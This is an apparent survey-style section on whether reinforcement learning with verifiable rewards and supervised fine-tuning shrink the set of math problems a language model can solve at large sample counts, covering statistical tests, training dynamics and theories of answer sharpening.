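Public checkpoints differ in their base models, data and length of training. The five models from Yang's forecasting test allow a more direct comparison of training methods, because they all started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and shared a pool of 8,000 training problems. Four were trained with GRPO for 100 updates, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 solutions per problem. One of the runs with groups of 4 had a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model. The fifth model was trained with SFT on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with reference solutions.

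A first evaluation, with 256 samples for each of 1,000 problems, showed no significant crossing. Yang then applied the paired method to the 3,000 problems used to check the forecasts, for every k up to 4,096.

| Training run | First k with a negative estimate | p-value for a loss | D(4096), in points | 95% band at k = 4,096 | Crossing confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 | 0.043 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 | No |
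| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 | 0.008 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 | Yes |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 | 0.045 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 | No |
| GRPO, groups of 4, weaker penalty | 216 | 0.075 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 | No |
| SFT | None | 1.00 | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 | No |

Only the run with groups of 8 has a confirmed crossing, with a first loss somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791. The runs with groups of 4 and 16 pass the one-sided test for a loss, but their bands never fall entirely below zero. The run with the weaker penalty passes neither test. A Holm correction across all five runs would leave only the result for groups of 8 significant.

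The estimates for all four GRPO models fall behind and stay behind, as Yang describes, but at k = 4,096 all four bands include zero, even the one for groups of 8. The losses are also small. The largest amounts to 17 of the 3,000 problems, while the same model's pass@1 rose by about 23 points.

The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model at every k, and the lower edge of its band never fell below zero. At k = 4,096 it led by 24 problems. This is good evidence that the SFT model avoided the loss estimated for the GRPO models, but it doesn't show why. SFT used a different set of solutions on fewer problems, and it raised pass@1 by only about 12 points. Truncation at 3,072 tokens may also have helped it, since the same base model hit a limit of about that size in 12.8% of its attempts in the audit of public checkpoints. Each method also had only one training run per setting, and the GRPO runs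 were far shorter than those behind DeepScaleR and ProRL.

### More problems or more samples per problem?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real loss. Yang estimated it by simulating new datasets from a statistical model fitted to the measured counts. The table compares four ways to allocate about a million solutions, half from the fine-tuned model and half from its base model. It uses the stricter error rate of 1% needed to correct for five tests.

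| Problems | Samples per problem | Power, DeepScaleR at 16k | Power, ProRL at 16k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 256 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 8,000 | 64 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

For DeepScaleR, testing 4,000 problems with 128 samples each gives a power of 0.88. Testing 1,000 problems with 512 samples costs the same but gives only 0.49. The variance of the estimated difference explains why:

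variance of D(k) = (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems) / m.

Here m is the number of problems. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the sampling noise. Adding problems also reduces the uncertainty about whether the test happened to contain too many problems that training made harder or easier.

This advice works only with enough samples per problem to reach the k where the loss occurs. ProRL's estimated curve at 16k crosses at k = 56, so 64 samples per problem barely reach the loss. With 64 samples, even 32,000 problems would give a power of only 0.03. An evaluator should therefore choose the largest k of interest, draw at least that many samples per problem, and then spend the rest of the budget on more problems.

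Small losses take many solutions to detect. A test with 0.80 power to detect ProRL's loss at the usual 5% error rate would need 8,000 problems with 256 samples per problem from each model, or 4.1 million solutions in total. The audit used 1,000 problems, which gave a power of only 0.21, so a non-significant result was likely even if the loss was real. These calculations assume that the true loss is as large as the estimated one. If the original estimate was too large by chance, the test would need to be even bigger.

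The choice is different when the only question is how two models compare on a fixed benchmark. Variation between problems isn't a source of error then, because a repeat of the test would use the same problems. For a score similar to pass@100, Ye estimated that confirming a 2.5-point difference on the 1,060 problems would take about four times as many samples per problem, or about 16 times as many problems with the number of samples kept at 128 per problem. These figures apply to Ye's more cautious method, which doesn't use the pairing.

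A test with 30 problems is too small for either purpose. A loss of 2% to 3% is less than one problem. If the fine-tuned model gained no problems, it would have to lose six, or 20 points, for the two-sided sign test used above to give a p-value below 0.05. The uncertainty can be wide even when researchers resample the problems in pairs. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports one difference in pass@256 of +5.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.7.

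### Temperature, checker errors and training data

Statistical tests measure uncertainty under the chosen settings, so they don't show whether different settings would reverse the result. Yang sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 for all the confirmed crossings. For the GRPO model trained with groups of 4, a fit relating success rates before and after training gave a break-even rate, below which training appears to make problems harder. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased that rate from about 3% to 7%. The fit is only a rough summary, but it shows that a crossing could move with temperature.

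Sampling settings can produce an apparent gain in pass@k. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) re-examined a technique that gives a model suggested concepts before it answers. In the original comparison, the baseline used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up half the probability. When Labiad and colleagues raised these settings to 1.0 and 0.95 for both methods, the reported gain in pass@50 disappeared in nearly all 25 combinations of model sizes. A fine-tuned model and its base model may also do best at different temperatures, so a shared setting can favour one of them. When Yue and colleagues adjusted the temperature to match the two models' entropy, the base model still led at large k.

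Checkers can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, often because of formatting. If fine-tuning teaches a model the expected format, some of its gain in pass@1 may come from having fewer correct answers rejected. Wrongly accepted answers matter more at large k. If each wrong solution has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being accepted, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 12% chance of appearing to solve it within 128 attempts, and a 64% chance within 1,024.

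Human checks confirm that rare successes are less trustworthy. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the share of accepted solutions that experts judged wrong rose from 28% to 35% and then 49% as the number of attempts needed to get one increased. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) identified 32 questions that pass@32 would count as solved because a model reached the correct final answer at least once in 32 attempts, but always through faulty reasoning.

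Lucky guesses could create a false large-k loss if the base model's answers are more varied and so more likely to include one. Yang reduced this risk by using problems without multiple-choice answers. Yang also rechecked all 4,224 of DeepScaleR's attempts at the 33 problems that only its base model had solved, and found no correct answers that the checker had missed. But this recheck doesn't test whether the base model's successes were valid. About 16 of the 33 problems depend on a single success in 128 attempts. If ten of those successes were invalid, the split would be 23 to 12 instead of 33 to 12, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Some of DeepScaleR's successes on the 12 problems that only it solved might also be invalid, which would partly offset the change.

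Overlap with the training data usually helps the fine-tuned model, so it is more likely to hide a loss than to create one. In the 1,000-problem test, DeepScaleR's gains at small k were larger on the half taken from its own training data. At the 32k limit, the crossing was confirmed only when Yang combined the two halves. Of the 1,060 problems that DeepScaleR had not trained on, the 633 from OlympiadBench were enough on their own to confirm it. Yang removed only the overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, so the other three RLVR models may have seen some of the problems during training. That could have hidden a small loss in the two 7B models.

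## At what point in training does the loss begin?

In most runs that researchers have followed checkpoint by checkpoint, pass@k at large k starts to fall early, while pass@1 is still rising quickly. It can keep falling after pass@1 has levelled off, so later training may lower pass@k with almost no gain in pass@1. Two large RLVR runs don't fit this pattern. Large-k pass@k partly recovered in one, and rose and then levelled off in the other.

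### The first epochs of RLVR

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (140 steps). The table averages their results on Minerva and OlympiadBench, with 256 solutions per problem.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The loss began before epoch 5. By then, pass@256 had already fallen by about half of its total decline, and pass@1 had made nearly all of its gain. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points and pass@256 fell by another 4.6, so a developer who watched only pass@1 would conclude that the last three quarters of the run made no difference.

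After epoch 5, the model's success rate on its training problems continued to rise, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at about 72%. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

They also evaluated three checkpoints from a run with a gentler algorithm, which gives correct solutions less weight and so learns mainly by penalising wrong ones. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@256.

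| Test | Base model | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.0 | 76.5 / 94.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 38.5 / 73.7 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 | 9.7 / 53.3 |

On OlympiadBench and Minerva, the base model has the highest pass@256, and every later checkpoint scores lower. On MATH-500, pass@256 peaks at epoch 5, but the model solves only two more problems there than the base model does. On AIME 2025, it peaks at epoch 10, with a lead of only one problem.

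The early losses in this run are also small. At epoch 5, the model had lost about seven of the 675 problems on OlympiadBench and four of the 272 on Minerva. The paper reports two OlympiadBench scores for the same algorithm after 20 epochs, 73.7% in this run and 74.6% elsewhere, so a difference of about one point may be noise. The loss of about 32 OlympiadBench problems by epoch 20 is harder to attribute to noise, although Yuan and colleagues trained only one model per method.

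Stopping early would have been a reasonable compromise. On Minerva, the checkpoint at epoch 5 has 80% of the final gain in pass@1 but only half of the final loss in pass@256.

Other runs also suggest an early start. Yang trained GRPO models for only 100 updates, and one had a confirmed crossing, though its estimated loss at k = 4,096 was less than a point. Longer training didn't reverse the decline for Huang and colleagues, whose average pass@64 fell when they extended GRPO from 200 to 500 steps.

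### Two runs with a different course

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, observed a fall followed by a slow rise. They used GRPO to train GURU-7B from Qwen2.5-7B on 92,000 problems in six areas, including mathematics, code, logic puzzles and questions about tables. They then compared checkpoints on AIME 2024, ARC-AGI's grid puzzles and Code I/O, where the model must give the inputs or outputs of short programs.

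Until about step 160, near the end of the first epoch, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly. Pass@k did not fully recover on AIME 2024, where GURU-7B's base model still overtakes it at k = 64. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested.

The entropy of GURU-7B's outputs also dropped quickly until step 160 and then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Raising top-p or the temperature improved pass@k at large k, so part of the early fall in pass@k may have come from sampling settings that hid rare solutions the model could still produce.

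By step 160, GURU-7B had trained on about 1.3 million sampled solutions. The 20-epoch run by Yuan and colleagues used about 1.1 million in total, so it may have ended before a recovery could begin. But that run repeated the same 7,500 problems 20 times, while GURU-7B was still seeing most of its problems for the first time, so more steps on a small training set might not have the same effect.

The most favourable result comes from the largest run, in which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took a trillion-parameter model straight from pretraining to RLVR (*Ring-Zero*). Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening, and conclude that RLVR first widens the range of problems a model can solve.

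The early rise has other possible explanations. The reward gave one point for a correct answer and another for the required format, so some of the rise may have come from learning to finish a solution and mark the answer. The limit on solution length also started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached 64,000, which let the model learn to write longer solutions.

The plateau could be a ceiling effect. After this stage of training, the model's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 89.1%. Pass@1024 can't be lower than pass@1, so on a test like this at most about three of the 30 problems could still be unsolved. That leaves pass@1024 little room to rise, and a loss would be hard to see too.

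It is also unclear whether size protected the model, because Tang and colleagues used a penalty that Yuan and colleagues did not. It penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which was replaced every 400 steps.

### A theory of two stages

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, propose that RLVR first narrows what a model can solve and then, if training continues for long enough, widens it. They derive this from the way a training step changes a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, their formula for the expected change simplifies to

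Δz(v) = η × π(v) × (r(v) − r̄),

where η is the learning rate, π(v) is the probability of option v, r(v) is its reward and r̄ is the model's current average reward. An option that the model rarely samples therefore changes slowly, however good it is.

Suppose a model has three options: a familiar one with a reward of 0.5, a rare one with a reward of 1, and a wrong one with a reward of 0. The table shows the change in each logit, in units of the learning rate, at two points in training.

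| Option | Early probability | Early change | Later probability | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.60 | +0.114 | 0.985 | −0.002 |
| Rare | 0.01 | +0.007 | 0.010 | +0.005 |
| Wrong | 0.39 | −0.121 | 0.005 | −0.003 |

Early on, training mostly shifts probability from the wrong option to the familiar one. The rare option becomes slightly less likely because the familiar one grows much faster. Once the wrong option has almost disappeared, the average reward is just above 0.5, and the familiar option is now worse than average. Training then begins to shift probability to the rare option.

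This second stage depends on the rare option earning more than the familiar one. In RLVR, all correct answers usually earn the same reward. Yao and colleagues reply that correction factors in the algorithm can make the effective rewards unequal, but if both options earn 1, the familiar one keeps becoming more likely and the rare one less likely. The example also covers only one problem, where both options earn a reward. If both count as correct, moving probability between them doesn't change pass@k. A loss at large k arises only if some other problem needs the rare option.

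The evidence from training runs is mixed. GURU-7B's fall and slow recovery match the proposed order, but pass@1024 in the trillion-parameter run rose first. Yao and colleagues plot entropy and greedy accuracy by training step but report pass@k only for finished models. Their GRPO model, trained from the same base model and on the same problems as Yuan and colleagues' run, matched the base model at k = 256 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 and solved two more problems than it on AIME 2024. These final scores can't show whether pass@256 fell and recovered during training.

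### Overconfidence in SFT

Large-k pass@k can fall even more steeply during SFT. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers without any reasoning, then tested it on 500 others.

| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@k, k ≈ 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
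| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Pass@1 rose with every epoch, while pass@256 fell by more than 20 points in total. The table starts at the end of epoch 1, so it shows degradation during training but doesn't compare the results with the base model. The same pattern appeared in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.

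They attribute the fall to overconfidence. SFT normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the given answer. This loss always decreases as the model becomes more confident in the training answers, and the model becomes more confident on new problems too, whether or not it is right. On a test of two problems, one model might be certain of its answer to each but right on only one, so its pass@k is 50% at every k. Another might give each correct answer a probability of 0.1. Its pass@1 is 10%, but it overtakes the first model at k = 7 and approaches 100% as k grows.

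To test this explanation, Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to its greedy answer on each test problem. These probabilities rose from epoch to epoch, but by the end only a small share of the most confident answers were correct. Taking more samples from such a model mostly repeats the same wrong answer.

Training on easy problems began to do harm within the first epoch. Chen, Raventós and colleagues calculated how a small training step on unseen problems of a given difficulty would affect a loss based on pass@256. At 11% of the way through the epoch, problems of every difficulty helped. At 86%, the second-easiest level no longer helped and the easiest did harm.

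Their remedy is to replace the cross-entropy loss with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

which rewards the model for producing the right answer at least once in N samples. The gradient for each example is then the ordinary one multiplied by

F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For N = 256, this factor is 0.88 at p = 0.001, 0.21 at p = 0.01 and about 0.00003 at p = 0.05. The model therefore learns almost nothing from an example once it is likely to solve it within 256 attempts. Models trained with a large N did better at large k and worse at small k, so no single N was best at every k.

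The direct-answer experiment exaggerates the problem for reasoning models. A model that answers without reasoning is close to guessing, and its high pass@256 after one epoch may reflect how widely it spreads its guesses more than its mathematical ability. When Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained the same base model on written reasoning, the fall almost disappeared. The changed loss in this table uses N = 64.

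| Epoch | Pass@1, cross-entropy | Pass@64, cross-entropy | Pass@1, changed loss | Pass@64, changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 51.2% | 5.0% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0% | 61.7% | 8.3% | 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 60.9% | 7.8% | 64.3% |

With cross-entropy, pass@64 fell by 0.8 points between epochs 3 and 5, about one standard error of the difference. After five epochs, pass@64 was 3.4 points higher with the changed loss than with cross-entropy, but pass@1 was 2.1 points lower.

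### SFT that goes on too long before RLVR

Too much SFT can also harm a later RLVR stage, even if pass@k is still high when SFT ends. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with written reasoning. They took checkpoints after different amounts of SFT, trained each one with GRPO for 400 steps, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. Before GRPO, pass@64 was between 89.7% and 93.2% at every checkpoint.

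| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 before GRPO gave the worst result afterwards. A developer who picked the starting point for RLVR by pass@1 would have chosen it.

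The size of the effect is uncertain. The scores during GRPO come from 20 samples on each of 40 problems, while those after GRPO come from a separate evaluation with 128 samples. The gap between the first and last rows is 32.5 points in one and 4.4 in the other. For the checkpoint with the most SFT, the score after GRPO is higher than the reported best score during it, so the two evaluations can't be directly comparable.

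Aphale and Liu attribute the result to a loss of variety. Longer SFT lowered the model's entropy, so its eight attempts at a training problem became more alike. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong. With eight attempts, more than half of the groups give no signal once p, the chance that a single attempt is right, falls below 0.083, because 0.917⁸ is about 0.5. In one seed, the model with the most SFT had a pass@1 of 8.5% after 50 steps of GRPO and 2.0% after 200. The lack of signal explains why this model stopped learning, but not why its pass@1 fell.

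The same experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose pass@1 before GRPO was 35% to 41%, produced no such reversal. Its best pass@10 was between 86% and 89% regardless of how long SFT lasted. The Qwen model's pass@1 collapsed along with its pass@10, so its failure wasn't hidden like the regressions seen in RLVR on mathematics. Aphale and Liu give no results after GRPO for k above 10.

### Problems solved earlier and failed later

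Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems from OlympiadBench, Minerva and AIME 2025 during their standard run, because a change in average pass@k doesn't show which problems a model gained or lost. The base model solved 711 of these problems at least once in 256 attempts. By epoch 20, the trained model failed all 256 attempts on 152 of those 711 and solved 38 that the base model had never solved. The counts put the base model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench at about 71%, compared with 78.5% in the tables above, so they seem to come from stricter scoring.

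Chance could explain many of the 152 locked problems, since the base model solved 61 of them only once. It is a less likely explanation for the 32 that the base model solved at least five times. If both models had the same success rate on a problem and together solved it five times in 512 attempts, the probability that all five successes came from the base model would be 3%.

The model also stopped solving some problems it had learned to solve earlier in training, which is sometimes called temporal forgetting. Of the 265 problems the base model never solved, the fine-tuned model solved 70 at epoch 2 but only 38 at epoch 20. The final checkpoint therefore failed at least 32 problems that the epoch 2 checkpoint had solved with the same number of attempts.

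Counting every problem that any earlier checkpoint solved would make forgetting look much worse. Across six checkpoints, the model solved 134 of the 265 problems at least once, and at the last checkpoint it solved 38 of those and failed the other 96. But six checkpoints give the model six times as many attempts as one. If a problem's success rate stayed at 0.001 throughout, the model would have a 78% chance of solving it at one or more checkpoints and a 23% chance at the last one. The ratio would therefore be almost the same as 134 to 38 even if the model had forgotten nothing.

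The bias is just as strong when each checkpoint gets a single sampled attempt. With eight checkpoints and a constant success rate of 0.3, the model would solve a problem at least once at an earlier checkpoint and fail it at the last one 64% of the time. A fair test of forgetting has to compare two checkpoints using the same number of attempts for each, and enough attempts to measure low success rates.

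### Averaging and extrapolating the weights

If an early checkpoint can still solve problems that the last one fails, combining the two may restore the ability to solve them. After seeing pass@k fall during SFT, Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either one. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint.

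Averaging the weights raised the average success rate and made the rates vary less between problems. Both changes raise the upper limit on pass@k. Raising the temperature improved one at the expense of the other. However, the decline in Gemma-2-2B was measured in pass@4 and pass@32, so this is weaker evidence about k in the hundreds.

For RLVR, the closest comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who interpolated between a base model and its GRPO version and found that pass@64 was also slightly higher partway between the two than at the GRPO model itself.

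Extrapolation instead projects weights beyond the trained ones. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, it improved performance on AIME 2024 up to a projected step of about 900, then hurt it. A straight line can follow training for a while, but the further it extends, the less likely it is to match the weights that real training would reach.

That experiment measured the rise and fall of accuracy per attempt, which can't show where large-k pass@k peaks. For example, suppose a test has 90 problems with p = 0.3 and ten with p = 0.02. Each unit of α along the line raises the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1 for the first group and lowers them by 1.5 for the second. The trained checkpoint is at α = 1, and larger values are extrapolations.

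| α | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 48.5% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 90.6% |

The most extreme extrapolation has the best pass@1 in the table, but judged by pass@256, training has overshot from the start. The reverse could also happen beyond projected step 900, with a model becoming less accurate per attempt while its answers became more varied, which might raise pass@256. Sampling a few hundred solutions per problem at several points along the line would distinguish these cases without further training.

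## Why do some problems stop being solved?

RLVR makes a model's samples more alike, and on some problems they converge on a wrong answer. Training seldom corrects this, because it draws only a few samples per problem and a rare correct solution may not be among them. Researchers still disagree about which problems this affects. On one account, training makes nearly all hard problems harder. In Yang's measurements, the loss instead comes from 2% to 3% of problems, while others of the same initial difficulty improve.

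### Rare successes that never turn up in training

An RLVR algorithm can reward a correct solution only if the model writes one during training. If the model's success rate on a problem is p per sample, the chance that a group of eight samples contains no correct solution is (1 − p)^8. Zhou calculates this chance for four success rates, and the last column adds the pass@256 implied by each rate.

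| Success rate p | Groups of eight with no correct solution | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 92% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | >99.9% |
| 0.10 | 43.0% | >99.9% |

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will probably solve it within 256 attempts. But in GRPO training with groups of eight attempts, 92% of its groups contain no correct solution and so give no direct signal. When one of the eight is correct, it has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong solution about −0.38, so a single success has a strong effect. However, the model may never produce one during training. In the 20-epoch runs of Yuan and colleagues, the model made 160 attempts at each training problem. If its chance of success stayed at 1%, all 160 would fail 20% of the time. At 0.2%, they would all fail 73% of the time.

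When a problem provides no training signal, any fall in its success rate comes from updates on other problems, which change the same weights. Test problems can only be affected this way, since training never samples them. In the comparison of six algorithms by Yue and colleagues, GRPO's pass@256 fell about as much on the training problems as on test problems from the same collection, so training directly on a problem gave no visible protection.

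### Training on problems that are already solved

Many of these updates come from problems whose pass@256 can barely rise, since even one success in eight samples suggests a pass@256 close to 1. Eight samples give only a rough estimate of a problem's success rate, so Yuan and colleagues average the sensitivity of pass@256 to that rate over its posterior distribution, starting from a uniform prior. The average is 8.73 for a group of eight samples with no correct solution, 0.27 for a group with one, and less than 0.01 for a group with two or more. Further training on a problem with two successes in eight can therefore raise pass@1 but adds almost nothing to pass@256.

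The standard run used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO that still rewards solutions when all eight in a group are correct. In that run, the share of training weight on groups with seven or eight correct solutions rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

Rewarding a frequent solution can make a rare one less likely because probabilities must add up to 1. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains this by splitting RLVR into two parts, following Zhu and colleagues (2025). One part raises the probability of correct samples and the other lowers the probability of wrong ones. Suppose a model uses method A with probability 0.30, method B with probability 0.01 and wrong methods the rest of the time. Both A and B solve the training problem. If training rewards A until its probability reaches 0.50, everything else shrinks in proportion and B falls to 0.007. If training instead penalises the wrong methods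 until A reaches 0.50, B rises to 0.017. The change in B makes little difference on the training problem, but a harder problem may be solvable only with B.

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove that rare solution methods can disappear even if training never misses a success. In one of their examples, a model can determine whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11 by comparing digits from left to right or by calculating, but only calculation works for comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0. In their toy model, the choice of method depends on the type of question, not the particular numbers. Training favours the method that works most often, and the probability of rarer methods eventually falls below any chosen level. The proof uses exact gradients, as if the algorithm had unlimited samples, and assumes no penalty for moving away from the base model.

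In theory, then, a loss can occur even without small groups. However, the toy model can't adapt its method to each question, so the conflict between easy and hard questions is built in. Bu and colleagues caution against applying the result directly to large models.

Yang measured how much real training narrows a model's answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem over 256 attempts, and the most common answer made up 51% of them. After GRPO, it gave 4.0 to 4.4 different answers, and the most common one made up 83% to 85%. The SFT model, whose pass@k did not fall at large k, gave 8.6 different answers, and the most common one made up 69%.

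### What the log-odds identity predicts

This narrowing helps if the surviving answer is right. An equation that Yang derives for an idealised form of RLVR shows when it might be wrong. The algorithm maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the base model's. In the general version that Yang uses, the best possible model gives each complete solution y a probability proportional to

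π_base(y)^s × exp(r(y)/λ),

where π_base(y) is the base model's probability for y, and r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The exponent s is 1 in ordinary KL-regularised training. A value above 1 sharpens the distribution by exaggerating the base model's existing preferences. Adding up the correct and the wrong solutions gives the success rate after training, q, in terms of the rate before, p:

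ln(q/(1 − q)) = s × ln(p/(1 − p)) + h + 1/λ.

The term h is ln(M_C/M_W). M_C is the sum of p^s over all correct solutions, where p is a solution's share of the total probability of correct solutions. M_W is the same sum for wrong solutions. For s > 1, the sum is larger when one solution dominates than when many are equally likely.

Suppose two problems each have p = 0.1, spread over ten equally likely correct solutions, and s = 2 and 1/λ = 2.

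| | Problem with one tempting error | Problem with scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 1 | 1,000, equally likely |
| M_C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| M_W | 1 | 0.001 |
| h | −2.3 | +4.6 |
| Success rate after training | 0.009 | 0.90 |

On one problem, sharpening strengthens the single tempting error more than any of the ten correct solutions, and this outweighs the effect of the reward. On the other, each correct solution starts out more likely than each wrong one, so sharpening and reward both favor the correct solutions. The base model's success rate alone isn't enough to predict which will happen.

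With s = 1, both sums equal 1 and h disappears. The odds of success then rise by the same factor on every problem, so no problem becomes harder to solve. Zhou reaches the same conclusion and infers that the loss must come from how finite training departs from this optimum. The identity therefore explains a loss only if real training also sharpens the base distribution, as the narrowing of answers suggests it does. The identity also applies to complete solutions rather than final answers, so M_W may still be small when a thousand differently worded solutions lead to the same wrong answer. In that case, the identity predicts a collapse onto that answer only if training treats those solutions as nearly the same.

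### Do all hard problems get harder?

On the uniform sharpening account, training makes every problem below some break-even success rate harder. Zhou's two-mode theory is an extreme version. It treats the base model's output on a problem as a mixture of a correct mode, with probability p, and a wrong mode. Training eventually commits to one of them: the correct mode if p is at or above a threshold, the wrong one otherwise. The change in the problem's pass@k is then

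(1 − p)^k at or above the threshold, and −[1 − (1 − p)^k] below it.

If fine-tuning raises a problem's per-sample success rate p to 1 when it starts above a threshold of 0.05, and lowers it to 0 when it starts below, the two metrics change by very different amounts. A problem that starts at p = 0.06 gains 94 points in pass@1 and practically nothing in pass@256, while one that starts at p = 0.01 loses one point in pass@1 and 92 points in pass@256.

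The theory predicts that most of the damage occurs on problems with p below 0.10 but pass@256 above 40%. Zhou measured the 39-point drop on this group, where GRPO left only 19% of the base model's entropy. The drop would probably have been much larger if the model had given only wrong answers after training, because pass@256 exceeds 90% for any p above 0.009. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since Zhou's counts of lost problems conflict.

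Yang's measurements don't fit either version. Two AIME 2024 problems both started at 14 successes in 128 attempts, but under ProRL one rose to 105 and the other fell to 0, so no threshold on the base success rate can separate them. When Yang fitted a single curve to ProRL's results, it predicted a crossing at k = 11, but the observed crossing was at k = 25.

That single curve also made training look worse for hard problems than it was on average. Its slope on the log-odds scale was 1.81 for ProRL and 1.24 for DeepScaleR, and a slope above 1 implies that problems below some success rate get harder. When Yang allowed problems with the same base rate to have different outcomes, the slopes fell to 0.84 and 0.96. In the new fit for ProRL, problems at p = 0.01 rise to about 0.07 on average, excluding a small share that drop to zero. The evidence is weaker for DeepScaleR because the 95% interval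 for its slope, 0.89 to 1.03, includes 1. In both fits, the average success rate on the hardest problems still fell slightly.

The next table sorts the 1,060 competition problems by how often the base model solved them in 128 attempts. The last two columns count the locked problems, which the RLVR model never solved.

| Base model's successes | Problems | Locked, DeepScaleR | Locked, ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
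| 1 | 27 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 to 4 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 8 | 26 | 5 | 3 |
| More than 8 | 849 | 1 | 5 |

Among the 27 problems that the base model solved only once, the ones the RLVR models still solved had a median of seven successes after training. Yang therefore describes a split in which some hard problems become several times easier and others drop to zero successes.

The first row exaggerates the split, though. If p were 1/128 and training changed nothing, 37% of these problems, or about 10 of the 27, would still show no success in the next 128 attempts. That is not far below the 12 and 16 observed. The problems that the base model solved five or more times are better evidence, because a problem with p = 5/128 would fail 128 times in a row only 0.6% of the time. DeepScaleR has six such locked problems and ProRL has eight.

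### What happens on the locked problems

DeepScaleR and ProRL each have 33 locked problems, or 3.1% of the test. The share was 1.8% to 2.3% in the other comparisons where Yang examined a crossing this way. Locked problems don't always produce a net loss, because a model may also solve problems that its base model never did. Skywork-OR1-7B had 22 locked problems but solved about 21 new ones, so its pass@128 was almost unchanged. DeepScaleR solved only 12 new ones.

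When Yang removed the locked problems, DeepScaleR's difference at k = 128 changed from −2.0 points to +1.2, ProRL's changed from −2.1 to +1.1, and the crossings disappeared. The crossings remained when Yang instead removed 33 problems with similar base success counts that the RLVR models could still solve.

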